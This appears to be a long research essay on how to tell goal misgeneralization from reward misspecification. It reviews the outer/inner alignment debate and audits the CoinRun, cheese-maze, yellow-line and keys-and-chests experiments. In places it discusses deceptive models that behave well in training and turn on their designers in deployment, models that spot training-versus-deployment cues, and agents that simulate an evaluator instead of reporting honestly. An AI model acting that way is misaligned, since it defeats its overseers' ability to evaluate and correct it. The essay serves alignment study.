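Reward models also disagree on ordinary inputs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on top of one small language model and had them score the same answers, all of which people had preferred. The scores varied substantially, and by more than a constant offset, which would have left the ranking of answers unchanged. The ten models also shared a partly trained foundation, so fully separate models would probably have disagreed even more, given the earlier finding about pretraining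 seeds.

So a developer can run the reward model on a new kind of misbehaviour and get a precise score. This result is authoritative about how that particular network would have scored the case, but it is weak evidence about whether the labellers' preferences covered it, because another model that fitted those preferences equally well might have given a very different score. Under Ngo's definition, the diagnosis could therefore depend on a random seed. This differs from the corridor, where the two rewards agreed on every training score. Two reward models usually disagree on some of the training answers too, so they would normally train different policies.

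### Human approval

When people give the reward directly, there is no reward function to run on a new situation, so we would have to ask them how they would score it. In the pull-request stories, the AI writes useful code, a programmer judges that it is useful, the programmer clicks "merge", and a computer records the reward. During training these steps always happen together, so the scores fit each step equally well as the thing being rewarded. In a discussion with Byrnes, a commenter suggested treating this as a separate problem from rewards that are undefined in strange new situations. Byrnes groups both under "ambiguity in the reward signal", because one step can happen without the others only in situations unlike those in training.

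Asking the programmers afterwards means deciding who to ask, what to show them and under what conditions. The human farms make the difference stark:

| Who gives the judgement | What they see | Probable judgement | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmers from training | The useless print statement alone | Reject | Goal misgeneralization |
| The programmers from training | The print statement and how the AI gets its merges | Reject | Goal misgeneralization |
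| The people in the farms | The print statement, under coercion | Merge | Reward misspecification |

Most people would rightly throw out the judgement given under coercion, because we know what the programmers were trying to achieve. The training record alone gives no reason to throw it out, since the record contains only clicks, which the farms also produce.

The choice is harder in an example from Friedl and colleagues that involves no coercion. An AI learns to predict whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer, and every label in training is right. The AI could learn to report whether code is correct or what the engineer would think, and both policies are optimal in training. They differ on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find. The engineer would call such code correct without help, but incorrect after someone pointed out the flaw. Both answers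 would be honest, and it isn't obvious which one would have determined the AI's score. If "would have" means under the procedure used in training, it is the mistaken one.

The formal treatment of this example has the same ambiguity. Friedl and colleagues model the training objective as the evaluator's best guess, given what the evaluator can observe. They prove that even if the evaluator never errs in training, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of one that honestly reports its own beliefs. They call this misgeneralization, but their definition of goal misgeneralization requires poor performance on the training objective. An agent that simulates the evaluator scores perfectly against the evaluator's best guess in every situation, even when that guess is wrong, so by their definition it has not misgeneralized.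 It fails only at honesty, which the developers wanted but the evaluator's feedback does not measure outside training.

People can also disagree with one another. The DeepMind researchers could not classify the detailed answers that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave to harmful requests. One of the model's developers guessed that the training scores for such answers were probably quite noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. If that guess is right, there was at best a probability that a randomly chosen labeller would approve, rather than a single human verdict to recover.

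Asking people about the new situation later is still useful, because developers learn what those people want now. But each labeller's answer is a new judgement, and unlike a program's output, it may change with the instructions, the evidence or the time of day.

### Explaining a failure and judging it

The commenter who suggested querying the reward thought it made no sense to use the answer to classify the model's failures. Even if we know what reward we would have given in an unseen situation, that reward had no causal influence on the trained model. Shah accepted this as a further reason to distrust the classification.

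The corridor example supports the causal part of this argument. Replacing the coin reward with the wall reward changes the score for every level where the coin and the wall are apart, but it doesn't change the network. To explain why the network runs to the wall, we have to look at the scores it received, its starting weights and its inductive bias.

A standard can be useful even if it had no causal influence on the network. The actual time has no effect on the hands of a stopped clock, but we need to know the time to see that the clock is wrong. In the same way, we need some standard to say that running past the coin is a failure. The designer's wishes already provide one, since a designer who wants coins is equally disappointed whether the reward program mentions coins or walls. The unseen scores only determine whether we call the failure "goal misgeneralization" or "reward misspecification",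 and in the corridor that choice corresponds to no difference in the training, the network or the harm.

In some systems, the scores for situations outside training do affect behavior. The robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied still uses its reward function to plan after deployment, so the score for lava determines whether it drives into lava. An agent that keeps learning after deployment will eventually receive scores for new situations, and those scores will then influence it like any others.

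Developers can also search for situations in which two goals lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a training method in which an adversary searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In the corridor, an adversary using the coin reward would soon move the coin away from the wall, and the agent would lose points until it learned to follow the coin. An adversary using the wall reward would find no shortfall, and the agent would keep running to the wall. The two designers would then end up with different networks. The method works only if the reward is correct in those unusual levels. The researchers assume that it is, but acknowledge that in practice reward functions may be wrong in such cases.

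If we test only whether the feedback on the actual training data was good, we don't need scores for unseen situations. Shah considers this a benefit of the test, but doubts that failures need sorting into the two categories at all. The test still relies on some hypothetical scores, because we can't tell whether a score was right without some idea of how the alternatives would have scored. Shah's example is a pull request that deliberately leaves out a requested feature because the feature would create a security hole. If the AI always implemented what the programmers asked for, they never scored such a refusal. But they saw the request and the code, so they are much better placed to say how they would have scored the refusal than a pull request from a human farm.

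## Should the training environment count as part of the specification?

In the idealized corridor, the coin designer and the wall designer wrote different reward functions, used the same levels and got the same network. Training levels that placed the coin on the ledge could have separated the two rewards. This suggests that the levels were at fault, and that a specification should include both the reward function and the levels. John Wentworth argued for this in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, and several researchers who use the terms outer and inner alignment disputed it at length in the comments.

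### Wentworth's argument

The argument starts from a formula that Hubinger had used to define outer alignment. A learner that maximizes expected reward looks for the policy

π* = argmax_π E[ Σₜ rₜ | π ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E is an average over possible runs, and argmax picks out the policy π with the highest average. The objective is outer aligned if π* fits our true goals. Wentworth takes the average over the training distribution and reasons as follows:

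1. Suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly in deployment.
2. If that policy is optimal for the objective, then maximizing the objective leads to bad behaviour. The objective was wrong, which is an outer alignment failure.
3. If the policy is not optimal, another policy would have scored higher in training, and the search failed to find it.
4. So if the objective is right and the search is complete, training never produces a bad policy.

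Several policies can tie for the highest average, so Wentworth also states a broader condition. The objective is correct only if every system that performs well in the training environment also performs well in deployment. Under this condition, a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct specification only if the search was incomplete.

Wentworth's argument also covers the deceptive model in Shah and colleagues' thought experiment, which behaves well until its designers deploy it. If that model earns the maximum reward in training, the objective gives its top score to a system that will later turn on its designers. He therefore counts this as a specification failure.

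Wentworth reserves "inner alignment failure" for cases where a learned system exploits a weakness in the search. The best example is a gene variant that raises its own odds of being inherited. A child normally has an even chance of inheriting either of a parent's two copies of a gene, but these variants are passed on more than half the time, so they can spread even while they somewhat reduce the organism's chances of reproducing. A complete search would in principle solve this problem, but no one can search every possible neural network. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network by small steps that may stop short of the best one.

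### Birth control and masturbation

Wentworth illustrates the argument with evolution. Natural selection corresponds to the training process, reproductive fitness to the reward, the ancestral environment to the training distribution, and the modern world to deployment.

A virus that spreads quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island may spread poorly on the mainland. The virus has no plans or goals, so it can't be pursuing the wrong goal. Wentworth attributes the failure to the objective, because fitness on the island was a poor stand-in for fitness on the mainland.

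The same diagnosis applies to birth control. In the ancestral environment, a disposition to want contraceptive pills did not reduce the number of offspring, because there were no pills. Even perfect optimization for ancestral fitness need not have removed it. Masturbation, however, was available to our ancestors. Wentworth presumes that it reduced their fitness slightly, too little for evolution to remove it quickly, and that a fully optimized ancestral human would not have done it. On that presumption, it is a failure of the search. One commenter doubted that it reduced fitness, suggesting that masturbation may improve sperm quality by clearing out old cells. If so, the example fails, but the principle still holds.

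The same distinction appears in the corridor if some training levels have the coin on the ledge. Suppose touching the coin always earns a reward of 10 points, and every deployment level has the coin on the ledge. One policy follows the coin, and another always runs to the wall.

| Share of training levels with the coin on the ledge | Average training reward, coin-follower | Average training reward, wall-runner | Wentworth's diagnosis if training produces the wall-runner |
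|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | Wrong objective |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | Incomplete search |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | Incomplete search |

Running to the wall is analogous to birth control in the 0% row and to masturbation in the 1% row. The reward function is the same in every row, so the diagnosis depends only on the training levels.

The 1% row also shows that Wentworth's two statements of the principle can disagree. Under the formula, the wall-runner is not optimal, so the search is at fault. Under the broader condition, a policy that collects 99% of the available reward has surely "performed well" in training, so the training setup is at fault when it fails in deployment. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that a nearly optimal policy can pursue the wrong goal when the revealing levels are rare enough. The broader condition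 is therefore more useful in practice, but it attributes fewer failures to the search.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo replied that deployment always differs from training. Designers cannot simulate every dangerous situation in advance, so Wentworth's definition would count practically every problem that first appears in deployment as an outer alignment failure. Ngo added that even if a dangerous situation did occur in training and the bad behaviour survived, one could still blame the training distribution for including that situation too rarely. In most of the AI disasters that worry Ngo, the system gains powers it lacked in training, so its behaviour would resemble the use of birth control, a technology absent from the environment humans evolved in, and almost never masturbation.

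Wentworth answered that training and deployment need not be identical. The training procedure only has to handle the kinds of change that matter, and researchers already attempt this by building systems that learn the causal structure behind their data. This goal is reasonable but does not fit the argument well. An architecture that favours coins over walls affects which of the tied policies training finds, but the policies remain tied. Under the "every system" standard, such an architecture helps only if it makes the wall-runner impossible to learn.

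Another commenter showed how demanding that standard is. If every training input had a 0 attached and every deployment input had a 1, with nothing else changed, a policy could behave well when it saw a 0 and badly when it saw a 1. On Wentworth's view, the objective would then already be wrong. Real systems can often detect equivalent signals, such as a date later than any in their training data.

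Ngo offered an alternative, in which bad behaviour is an outer alignment problem if the training reward function, or a natural extension of it, would have rewarded it highly. It is an inner alignment problem if the system is a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve a goal, and it deliberately chose the behaviour to achieve that goal. Anything else is a failure of robustness. Wentworth tried to restate the original argument using these definitions, arguing that if the reward function rates the behaviour highly, the objective was wrong, and if it does not, the training process failed to optimize.

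The second half of that reply does not follow. In the 0% row, the wall-runner gets no coin reward on a ledge level, yet it earned the maximum reward in training, so more optimization on the same levels would not have changed it. The reply works only if the objective already includes the training levels, which is the point in dispute.

Ngo then said the disagreement came from Wentworth treating outer alignment as the choice of both a reward function and an environment, while Ngo meant only the reward function. Ngo argued that the narrower meaning was the common one, quoting Hubinger and others who described inner misalignment as a policy doing well in training but pursuing something else in new situations. Wentworth replied that whatever the remaining problem was called, even "silly beans", a right objective and a complete search would rule it out.

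### An average over which data?

Hubinger meant the average in the formula for π* to include deployment, as the "unlimited data" in the definition of outer alignment does. Wentworth had taken the average over training alone. On Hubinger's reading, the wall-runner in the 0% row is not optimal for the coin reward, because deployment includes ledge levels where it earns nothing. So the coin reward is correct, and the failure is one of inner alignment or robustness.

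Counting the training environment as part of the specification also changes how deception is classified. Hubinger always classes it as an inner alignment failure, because a deceptive model must misbehave on some input, and a model that is optimal on all the data cannot. One commenter imagined a model that answers every input correctly but exploits the computer it runs on while doing so. Hubinger was willing to count such side effects as part of the model's output.

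As with the MRI scans, Wentworth objected that the mix of data matters, since a misbehaving input could be rare in the combined data and common in deployment. Soon after the exchange, Hubinger set out a fuller scheme in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). There, an agent will always act acceptably if it has the following three things, though it might also do so without all of them:

- an objective that is outer aligned, so that every model optimal for it, given perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do something acceptable to people;
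- *objective robustness*, meaning that the goal which best describes the agent's behaviour agrees with the objective it trained on;
- *capability robustness*, meaning that it pursues that goal competently in new situations too.

In this scheme, inner alignment is only the form that objective robustness takes when the agent is a mesa-optimizer. The wall-runner has an outer-aligned objective and behaves competently, so it lacks objective robustness.

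Ngo saw a problem with the infinite data, because a model only receives a finite number of inputs and could score perfectly by memorizing the answers. Ngo asked whether Hubinger meant every input that the model *could* encounter. Hubinger said no, because that would rely on a counterfactual and be harder to define, and required optimal answers only on the inputs the model actually receives. Another commenter pointed out that a memorizing model is then always among the optimal ones, so if we don't regard such a model as aligned, no objective can be outer aligned.

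Hubinger has sometimes kept the environment out of the specification, but in another discussion grouped it with the objective under outer alignment, and put the architecture, inductive biases and optimization procedure under inner alignment. Wentworth's usage was therefore less unusual than Ngo suggested.

### Shah's split and Wentworth's update

Rohin Shah proposed a division that doesn't require averaging over unavailable data. Outer alignment means that the reward function "incentivizes good behavior on the training distribution". Inner alignment, or robustness, means that the learned policy behaves well on the deployment distribution. In the corridor with no ledge levels, the coin reward encourages good behaviour in training, but the policy behaves badly in deployment. We can therefore call the wall-runner an inner alignment failure without deciding what the reward would have been on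 a ledge.

Under this split, good behaviour in deployment is the aim, and good incentives in training are useful only as a means to it. Shah would not mind a wrong reward if designers got good deployment behaviour in some other way. Shah also suggested a variant in which outer alignment means good behaviour in training and inner alignment means *non-catastrophic* behaviour in deployment. Outer alignment then concerns whether the system is useful, and inner alignment concerns whether it is safe.

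Shah objected that Hubinger's version requires designers to consider every situation that could come up before they can show that an objective is correct. Shah would rather make that part of inner alignment. Shah also argued that a standard covering only behaviour in training is easier to check and matches what existing proposals for better rewards can guarantee. But Shah's split accepts reward functions that are absurd outside training, such as one that gives a large bonus for lava when no training map contains any. Designers have to catch these by checking how the policy behaves in deployment.

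Wentworth then added an update to the post, which accepted that the two sides had used the words differently. Ngo and Hubinger, in Wentworth's account, treated generalization errors as inner alignment failures almost by definition, and defined outer alignment so as to leave such errors out. Hubinger disputed part of this description, but agreed that generalization errors can occur with or without a mesa-optimizer. Wentworth thought that these definitions divided the subject sensibly, though the names had been misleading, and restated the result as a sum:

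outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization ⇒ alignment

This version has a separate term for generalization error, which the original argument included in the objective. The wall-runner has a correct reward function and a complete search, so its only error is in generalization. Under the revised definitions, Wentworth's result therefore allows a system to learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The original conclusion, that this cannot happen when the specification is correct, holds only if the specification includes the training environment.

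Wentworth maintained one substantive claim, which Ngo and the others had not been arguing about. He held that generalization errors affect viruses as well as planners, so a mesa-optimizer adds a separate problem only when it exploits flaws in the search.

### Where the levels belong in the mathematics

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. Most versions add a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. If we model the corridor as an MDP whose state includes the coin's position, the starting distribution specifies that the coin always starts next to the wall. Moving the coin to the ledge changes that distribution, and therefore the MDP, even though the reward function stays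 the same. This supports Wentworth, because the agent trained on one task and was deployed on another.

"Optimal" has two meanings here. Textbooks often call a policy optimal if it does as well as possible from every state, including states that no run ever reaches. Such a policy would go for the coin on the ledge, because "agent on square 1, coin on the ledge" is a state of the MDP even if no training run starts there. The formula for π* requires only the highest average from the given starting distribution, so the policy can do anything in states that it never reaches. This weaker meaning is the relevant one for what the agent learns, because training gives it feedback only on the states it visits.

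For training that uses many levels, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses an *underspecified* Markov decision process:

M = ⟨Θ, A, S, I, T⟩

Θ is the set of possible levels, A the actions and S the states. I gives the starting states for each level, and T gives the transition rule for each level. Fixing one level θ yields an ordinary MDP without a reward. The researchers keep the reward function R outside the list so that they can compare several goals in one environment. They also keep the level distribution Λ outside it. Training and deployment are then two distributions, Λ_train and Λ_deploy, over the same set of levels. The value of a policy π is its average over the levels:

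V(π; Λ) = E_{θ∼Λ}[ V(π; θ) ]

In this notation the corridor has two levels, "coin at the wall" and "coin on the ledge". The reward function R is the same in training and deployment, so Ngo can point to R as the goal. But ordinary training maximizes V(π; Λ_train), the average of R's scores over the training distribution Λ_train, which supports Wentworth.

Whether Λ is part of the task or only a way of sampling it depends on what the policy observes. In the basic version of the model, the policy observes the level and can behave differently in each, so it gets the best average by doing the best thing in every level, whatever the proportions. The coin-follower is the best policy at 1% and 20% in the table, and would be at 90%. As long as every level has some chance of appearing and the search is complete, the proportions affect only how training proceeds.

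If the policy cannot see the level, the proportions matter even for a perfect learner. Suppose the agent must choose the wall or the ledge before it can see the coin. If the coin is on the ledge in a share p of the levels, choosing the ledge earns 10p on average and choosing the wall earns 10(1 − p), so the wall is better when p is below one half and the ledge is better when p is above it. If p is 30% in training and 70% in deployment, the best policy in training is the wrong one in deployment, even though the reward function is correct and every level appeared in training. The best policy depends on the proportions, so it makes sense to count them as part of the task.

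A level that never appears in training is a harder case. If Θ includes it, the designers intended the agent to handle it but failed to sample it. Otherwise, they have given the agent a new task. The mathematics doesn't settle which is true, because the designers choose what goes into Θ. In the coin game, including the ledge seems natural because the rules allow a coin there. When a robot moves from a simulation to a real warehouse, nobody has a complete list of levels to consult.

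The paper on the underspecified model assumes that designers can train on the revealing levels once they identify them, for example in a simulator or a learned world model. Its method cannot help if every level accessible before deployment fits both goals. For such cases, the paper points to work on agents that recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

### Dividing the responsibility

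Later definitions treated the environment differently without settling whether it belongs in the specification. In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022), Jacob Hilton described outer alignment as a problem of data quality, solved when the training data correctly favours aligned over unaligned behaviour. Asked what that meant, Hilton said that in reinforcement learning, some aligned policy must get a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy.

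If "aligned" describes a policy's behaviour everywhere, Hilton's definition comes very close to Wentworth's original condition. Whenever a best-scoring policy exists, an aligned policy beats all the unaligned ones exactly when every best-scoring policy is aligned. In the corridor with no ledge levels, the coin-follower only ties with the wall-runner, so the definition counts the case as an outer alignment failure. One ledge level in a thousand would satisfy the definition, though the coin-follower would lead by only 0.01 points. Hilton accepted that good data does not guarantee robustness, and had not meant to play down its importance.

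One commenter objected to calling outer alignment a data problem. The commenter argued that some dataset would fix almost any failure, but the right cosmic rays striking a processor would also produce an aligned system, and knowing that a fix exists does little to help designers find it. The commenter thought designers should choose the data and the architecture together, guided by a theory of how the system will learn. Hilton answered that several leading proposals, including debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, use ordinary training objectives and would fail without good data.

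In *Reframing inner alignment* (2022), David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, credits Wentworth with separating the question "Are you optimising for the right thing?" from "Did you optimise for it enough?" But Dalrymple's objective scores a policy on everything it might do, including in deployment, while Wentworth's 2020 argument used an average over the training levels. The wall-runner therefore changes category again. On Dalrymple's account, its designers had the right objective but did not optimize for it enough, because the levels they sampled covered only part of that objective.

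Erik Jenner, a commenter, noted that this requires the scoring function to do an unusual amount, including detecting deceptive policies. Dalrymple replied that a deceptive policy must do something bad in some course of events, and that the function would simply give that course a bad score. The difficulty is describing the environment realistically. Jenner pointed out that if the description differs from the real world, a policy could detect the difference, behave well in the described world and do harm in the real one.

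Dalrymple conjectured that this risk would grow only in proportion to the error in the description, so that a 1% error would add about a 1% chance of failure. The error here is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that the description and the world assign to any one event. If a disaster has probability zero in the description and no event's probability is off by more than 1%, the disaster's real probability is at most 1%. The error must be measured over the whole deployment, though, because a description that is off by 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps could be off by as much as 63% over all of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

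A reply to *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, the post that proposed dividing responsibilities in advance, proposes a weaker requirement. Under it, the reward process only has to lead to good enough outcomes if the actual AI, as its developers use it, maximizes the reward as well as it can. The reward process does not have to work for a far more capable system or in every conceivable environment. A separate process must then ensure that the AI does try to maximize the reward, including in new circumstances. The reply explicitly leaves out situations to which the reward process does not apply at all.

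Other work treats the environment as a separate cause of failure. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a paper in which a team led by Pin-Yu Chen says that a model can exploit hidden correlations and shortcut signals in its environment even if the reward function is correct. The designers are still responsible for both the environment and the reward, since they choose them.

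Some researchers doubt that the work will divide along these lines. Paul Christiano, quoted by davidad, describes specifying the right reward and then training a system to pursue it as one particular strategy, "like a two step plan", and does not expect the problems to divide into outer and inner ones. Alex Turner goes further in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). Turner compares human values with the brain's reward circuitry, rather than with evolution as Wentworth does, and concludes that our values are themselves inner alignment failures, because people learned to care about things other than their brains' reward. Turner does not think that a good training process for AI must prevent the same thing.

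## Was the reward really correct in the coin, maze and key experiments?

The experiments behind the original claim let us test these definitions on real cases. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in four simple games and reported that each agent pursued a goal other than the one its reward described. Four questions establish in which senses each reward was correct:

1. *Did training ever reward behaviour the designers did not want?* If it never did, the reward was correct on the training data.
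2. *Does the written reward score the agent's behaviour in the test as the designers would?* If it does, the reward was also right about the new situations that exposed the failure, though it might be wrong about others.
3. *Did training contain distinguishing situations?* If it did not, the training setup was at fault in Wentworth's sense, however good the reward.
4. *Did the designers settle the intended goal before the test?* If they did not, it is unclear what would have counted as passing.

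We have to ask what goal was intended because Langosco and colleagues define the intended objective as the reward the agent trained on, which means no training reward can be incorrect. Evidence of what the designers wanted has to come from somewhere else, such as the rules of the game. Because the researchers were also hoping to see their agents fail, "intended" here can only mean what someone seriously trying to build such an agent would have wanted.

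| Experiment | Unwanted behaviour rewarded in training? | Written reward right about the test behaviour? | Distinguishing situations in training? | Goal settled before the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cheese in the top-right corner | No | Yes | Depends on the size of the corner and the proxy | Yes |
| Yellow line | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Keys and chests | No | Yes, by a small margin | No surplus keys | Yes |

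### The coin game

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. It belongs to Procgen, a collection of games whose levels a program generates so that agents cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end next to a wall.

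The reward in the coin experiment was correct. The agent scored only when it touched the coin, and the same reward program applies to the test levels. Collecting the coin was also the goal of the game before the experiment. The learning algorithm slightly altered the signal by normalizing the rewards and adding a small bonus for unpredictable actions to encourage exploration, but neither change involved coins or walls.

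The original training levels, however, never separated reaching the coin from reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the same reward program but put the coin in a random place in some levels. Agents trained with random coins in just 2% of levels missed the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares helped more.

Shah and colleagues replicated the result at DeepMind with a different learning algorithm and a network that had a memory, averaging over 10 random seeds with 1,000 test episodes each. They had nearly 100 million generated levels for training, but this variety did not help while every level had its coin at the end. When they varied the coin's horizontal position over the rightmost 20% of the level, agents collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where they had never seen one. Positions came in steps of 10%, so the coin was short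 of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. In videos they published, the agent trained with the coin always at the end still dodges monsters skilfully, but it goes to the end and the episode times out with no reward.

The coin seems to have had some influence on the original agent. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Their agent missed it less often than that. In the DeepMind replication, however, making the coin invisible left the agent's rewards nearly unchanged. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent in *CoinRun* with a simple program that always moved right, sometimes jumping or ducking. Over 50,000 levels, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of cases and the simple program in 55.50%. Armstrong and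 colleagues attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels gave the agent little extra reward for seeking the coin. If an agent running right misses a randomly placed coin about 45% of the time, it loses an average of 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points per level by ignoring the coin, less than 1% of the maximum. Even this small loss was evidently enough to affect what the agent learned.

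Both "move right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels, so Langosco and colleagues tested which proxy the agent had learned. The learning algorithm trains two networks together, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's behaviour fits "move right", while the critic had learned to value the wall.

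This makes it harder to say whether the training signal was correct. The algorithm updates the actor according to whether an action turned out better or worse than the critic predicted, so a mistaken critic can distort the feedback even when every reward is right. In the original training levels, valuing the wall did no harm because the coin was always beside it. The researchers point out that an actor could also misgeneralize when its critic has learned the true values.

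### The cheese in the corner

In Procgen's maze game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese, which is normally placed at random. Following a suggestion by Evan Hubinger, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top-right corner of every training maze. When they returned it to random places, the agent went to the corner. The reward gives 10 points for reaching the cheese wherever it is, so it still matches what someone designing a cheese-seeking mouse would want. Unlike CoinRun, where the coin is at the end of the level by default, the original maze game already had levels that distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, and the researchers removed them from training.

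They then restored some randomness by letting the cheese appear anywhere in a region at the top right, which ranged from 1-by-1 to 16-by-16 squares. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Even a 16-by-16 region covers only about 41% of the largest mazes, which are 25 by 25.

Whether these mazes could distinguish the intended goal from a proxy depends on the proxy. Suppose the cheese is always placed in a region of 5 by 5 squares in the top-right corner. A mouse that goes to the corner square and stays there will miss most of the cheese, so training provides plenty of evidence against that goal. But a mouse that heads for the top-right area and takes any cheese it comes near will nearly always succeed, so training does almost nothing to correct it. An experimenter who considers only the first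 proxy would conclude that the training mazes were adequate.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the 5-by-5 region. They generated 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing the cheese nearby drew the mouse towards it.

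The researchers also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. By raising just one of that layer's 32,768 numbers, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose. So this network had learned both to find cheese and to head for the corner, and which of the two guided it depended on the maze. At least in this version of the experiment, the correct reward partly taught the intended goal, so it is too simple to say that the network learned the wrong one.

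### The yellow line

In the yellow-line experiment, a yellow line replaced the cheese and appeared at a random spot in each training maze. In the test, the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

Every training score was correct, because the designers wanted the agent to reach the yellow line. But the researchers left open whether the agent was meant to collect lines in general. If the program rewarded only yellow lines, the agent could not have done better by choosing the red line, so the test mazes would not be distinguishing situations.

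Another problem is that in roughly half the tests the agent could not see the red line it supposedly rejected. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. When visible, either object took up between one and four coloured pixels.

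The same fault affected training. The agent got 10 points for reaching the line whether or not the line was visible, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a rule, such as following the left wall, for mazes where it couldn't see the line. Those rewards were correct, since the agent did reach the line. But they depended on something the agent couldn't observe, so it couldn't learn from them to look for lines.

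To remove these problems, the researchers redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. They trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it to the gem. This difference is surprising because a person would describe both tests as a choice between the right shape and the right colour.

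They favour the explanation that each agent's choice depended on which colour channel it had learned to use. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green, so agents that had learned to detect the yellow line by its green component would go for the green line, and agents that used the red component would go for the gem. If so, these agents learned to pursue one component of a colour, a goal the designers would not have thought to name. Descriptions such as "it prefers colour to shape", "collect lines" or "collect yellow things" don't capture it.

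### Keys and chests

The last game, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from an idea by Matthew Barnett, has keys and chests scattered through a maze. The agent picks up any key it touches. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

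In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen.

Training could not discourage this, because the agent never encounters a surplus key in training and so never learns that one is worthless. Take a training maze with 3 keys and 6 chests. After the agent has opened m chests, 3 − m keys remain, whether in the maze or in its inventory, and 6 − m chests remain closed. There are always 3 more closed chests than keys, so every key the agent can find will open a chest. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, there are always 3 more keys than closed chests.

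Training did provide evidence against some proxies. An agent that collected keys but never opened a chest would have earned no reward, so the trained agent learned to visit chests too. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were an easier goal because the agent encounters them more often than it earns rewards.

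Under the written reward, hoarding keys does score below the best behaviour, but often by very little. An agent that collects all 6 keys and then opens all 3 chests gets as many points as one that collects only 3 keys, and loses value only through delay. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 100-step detour cuts the value of the delayed chests by about 10%. The loss is much larger when the agent chases the pictures of keys it already holds and leaves chests closed.

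Langosco and colleagues report that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training. This drop is hard to interpret because changing the numbers of keys and chests can also change the highest possible reward. Comparing the agent's reward with the highest possible reward in the same mazes would show how much the agent lost through its misdirected behaviour.

### "Perfectly specified" and "underspecified"

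According to the audit, none of the four games rewarded unwanted behaviour, but the training levels in every game failed to separate the intended goal from some proxy, except in the versions with more varied coins and cheese. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge both facts. They write of a "perfectly specified" reward function, but also say that the mapping from state to reward was underspecified in the coin and maze games. They add that this makes the failure unavoidable if the learning algorithm's inductive biases do not match the intended behaviour.

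These statements are compatible if the first is about the program and the second is about the scores it produced in training, because a program that rewarded reaching the wall would have produced the same scores. After the yellow-line experiment, the researchers write that more varied environments or a different inductive bias may be needed "to specify the intended OOD behavior", where OOD (out-of-distribution) means outside the training situations. They use "specify" much as Wentworth does, to cover the levels as well as the reward.

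### Learning two rewards from the same scores

Armstrong and colleagues tried to make an agent recognize that its scores were ambiguous. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), works in several steps:

1. The agent trains on ordinary CoinRun levels and records which situations earned a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mostly right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps. It receives no rewards there.
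3. The algorithm compares these images with the training record and produces two candidate reward functions. In this case one gave high scores for reaching the right-hand end and the other for reaching the coin.
4. The agent either maximizes the average of the two candidates, or shows a person one high-scoring image for each and asks which is right.
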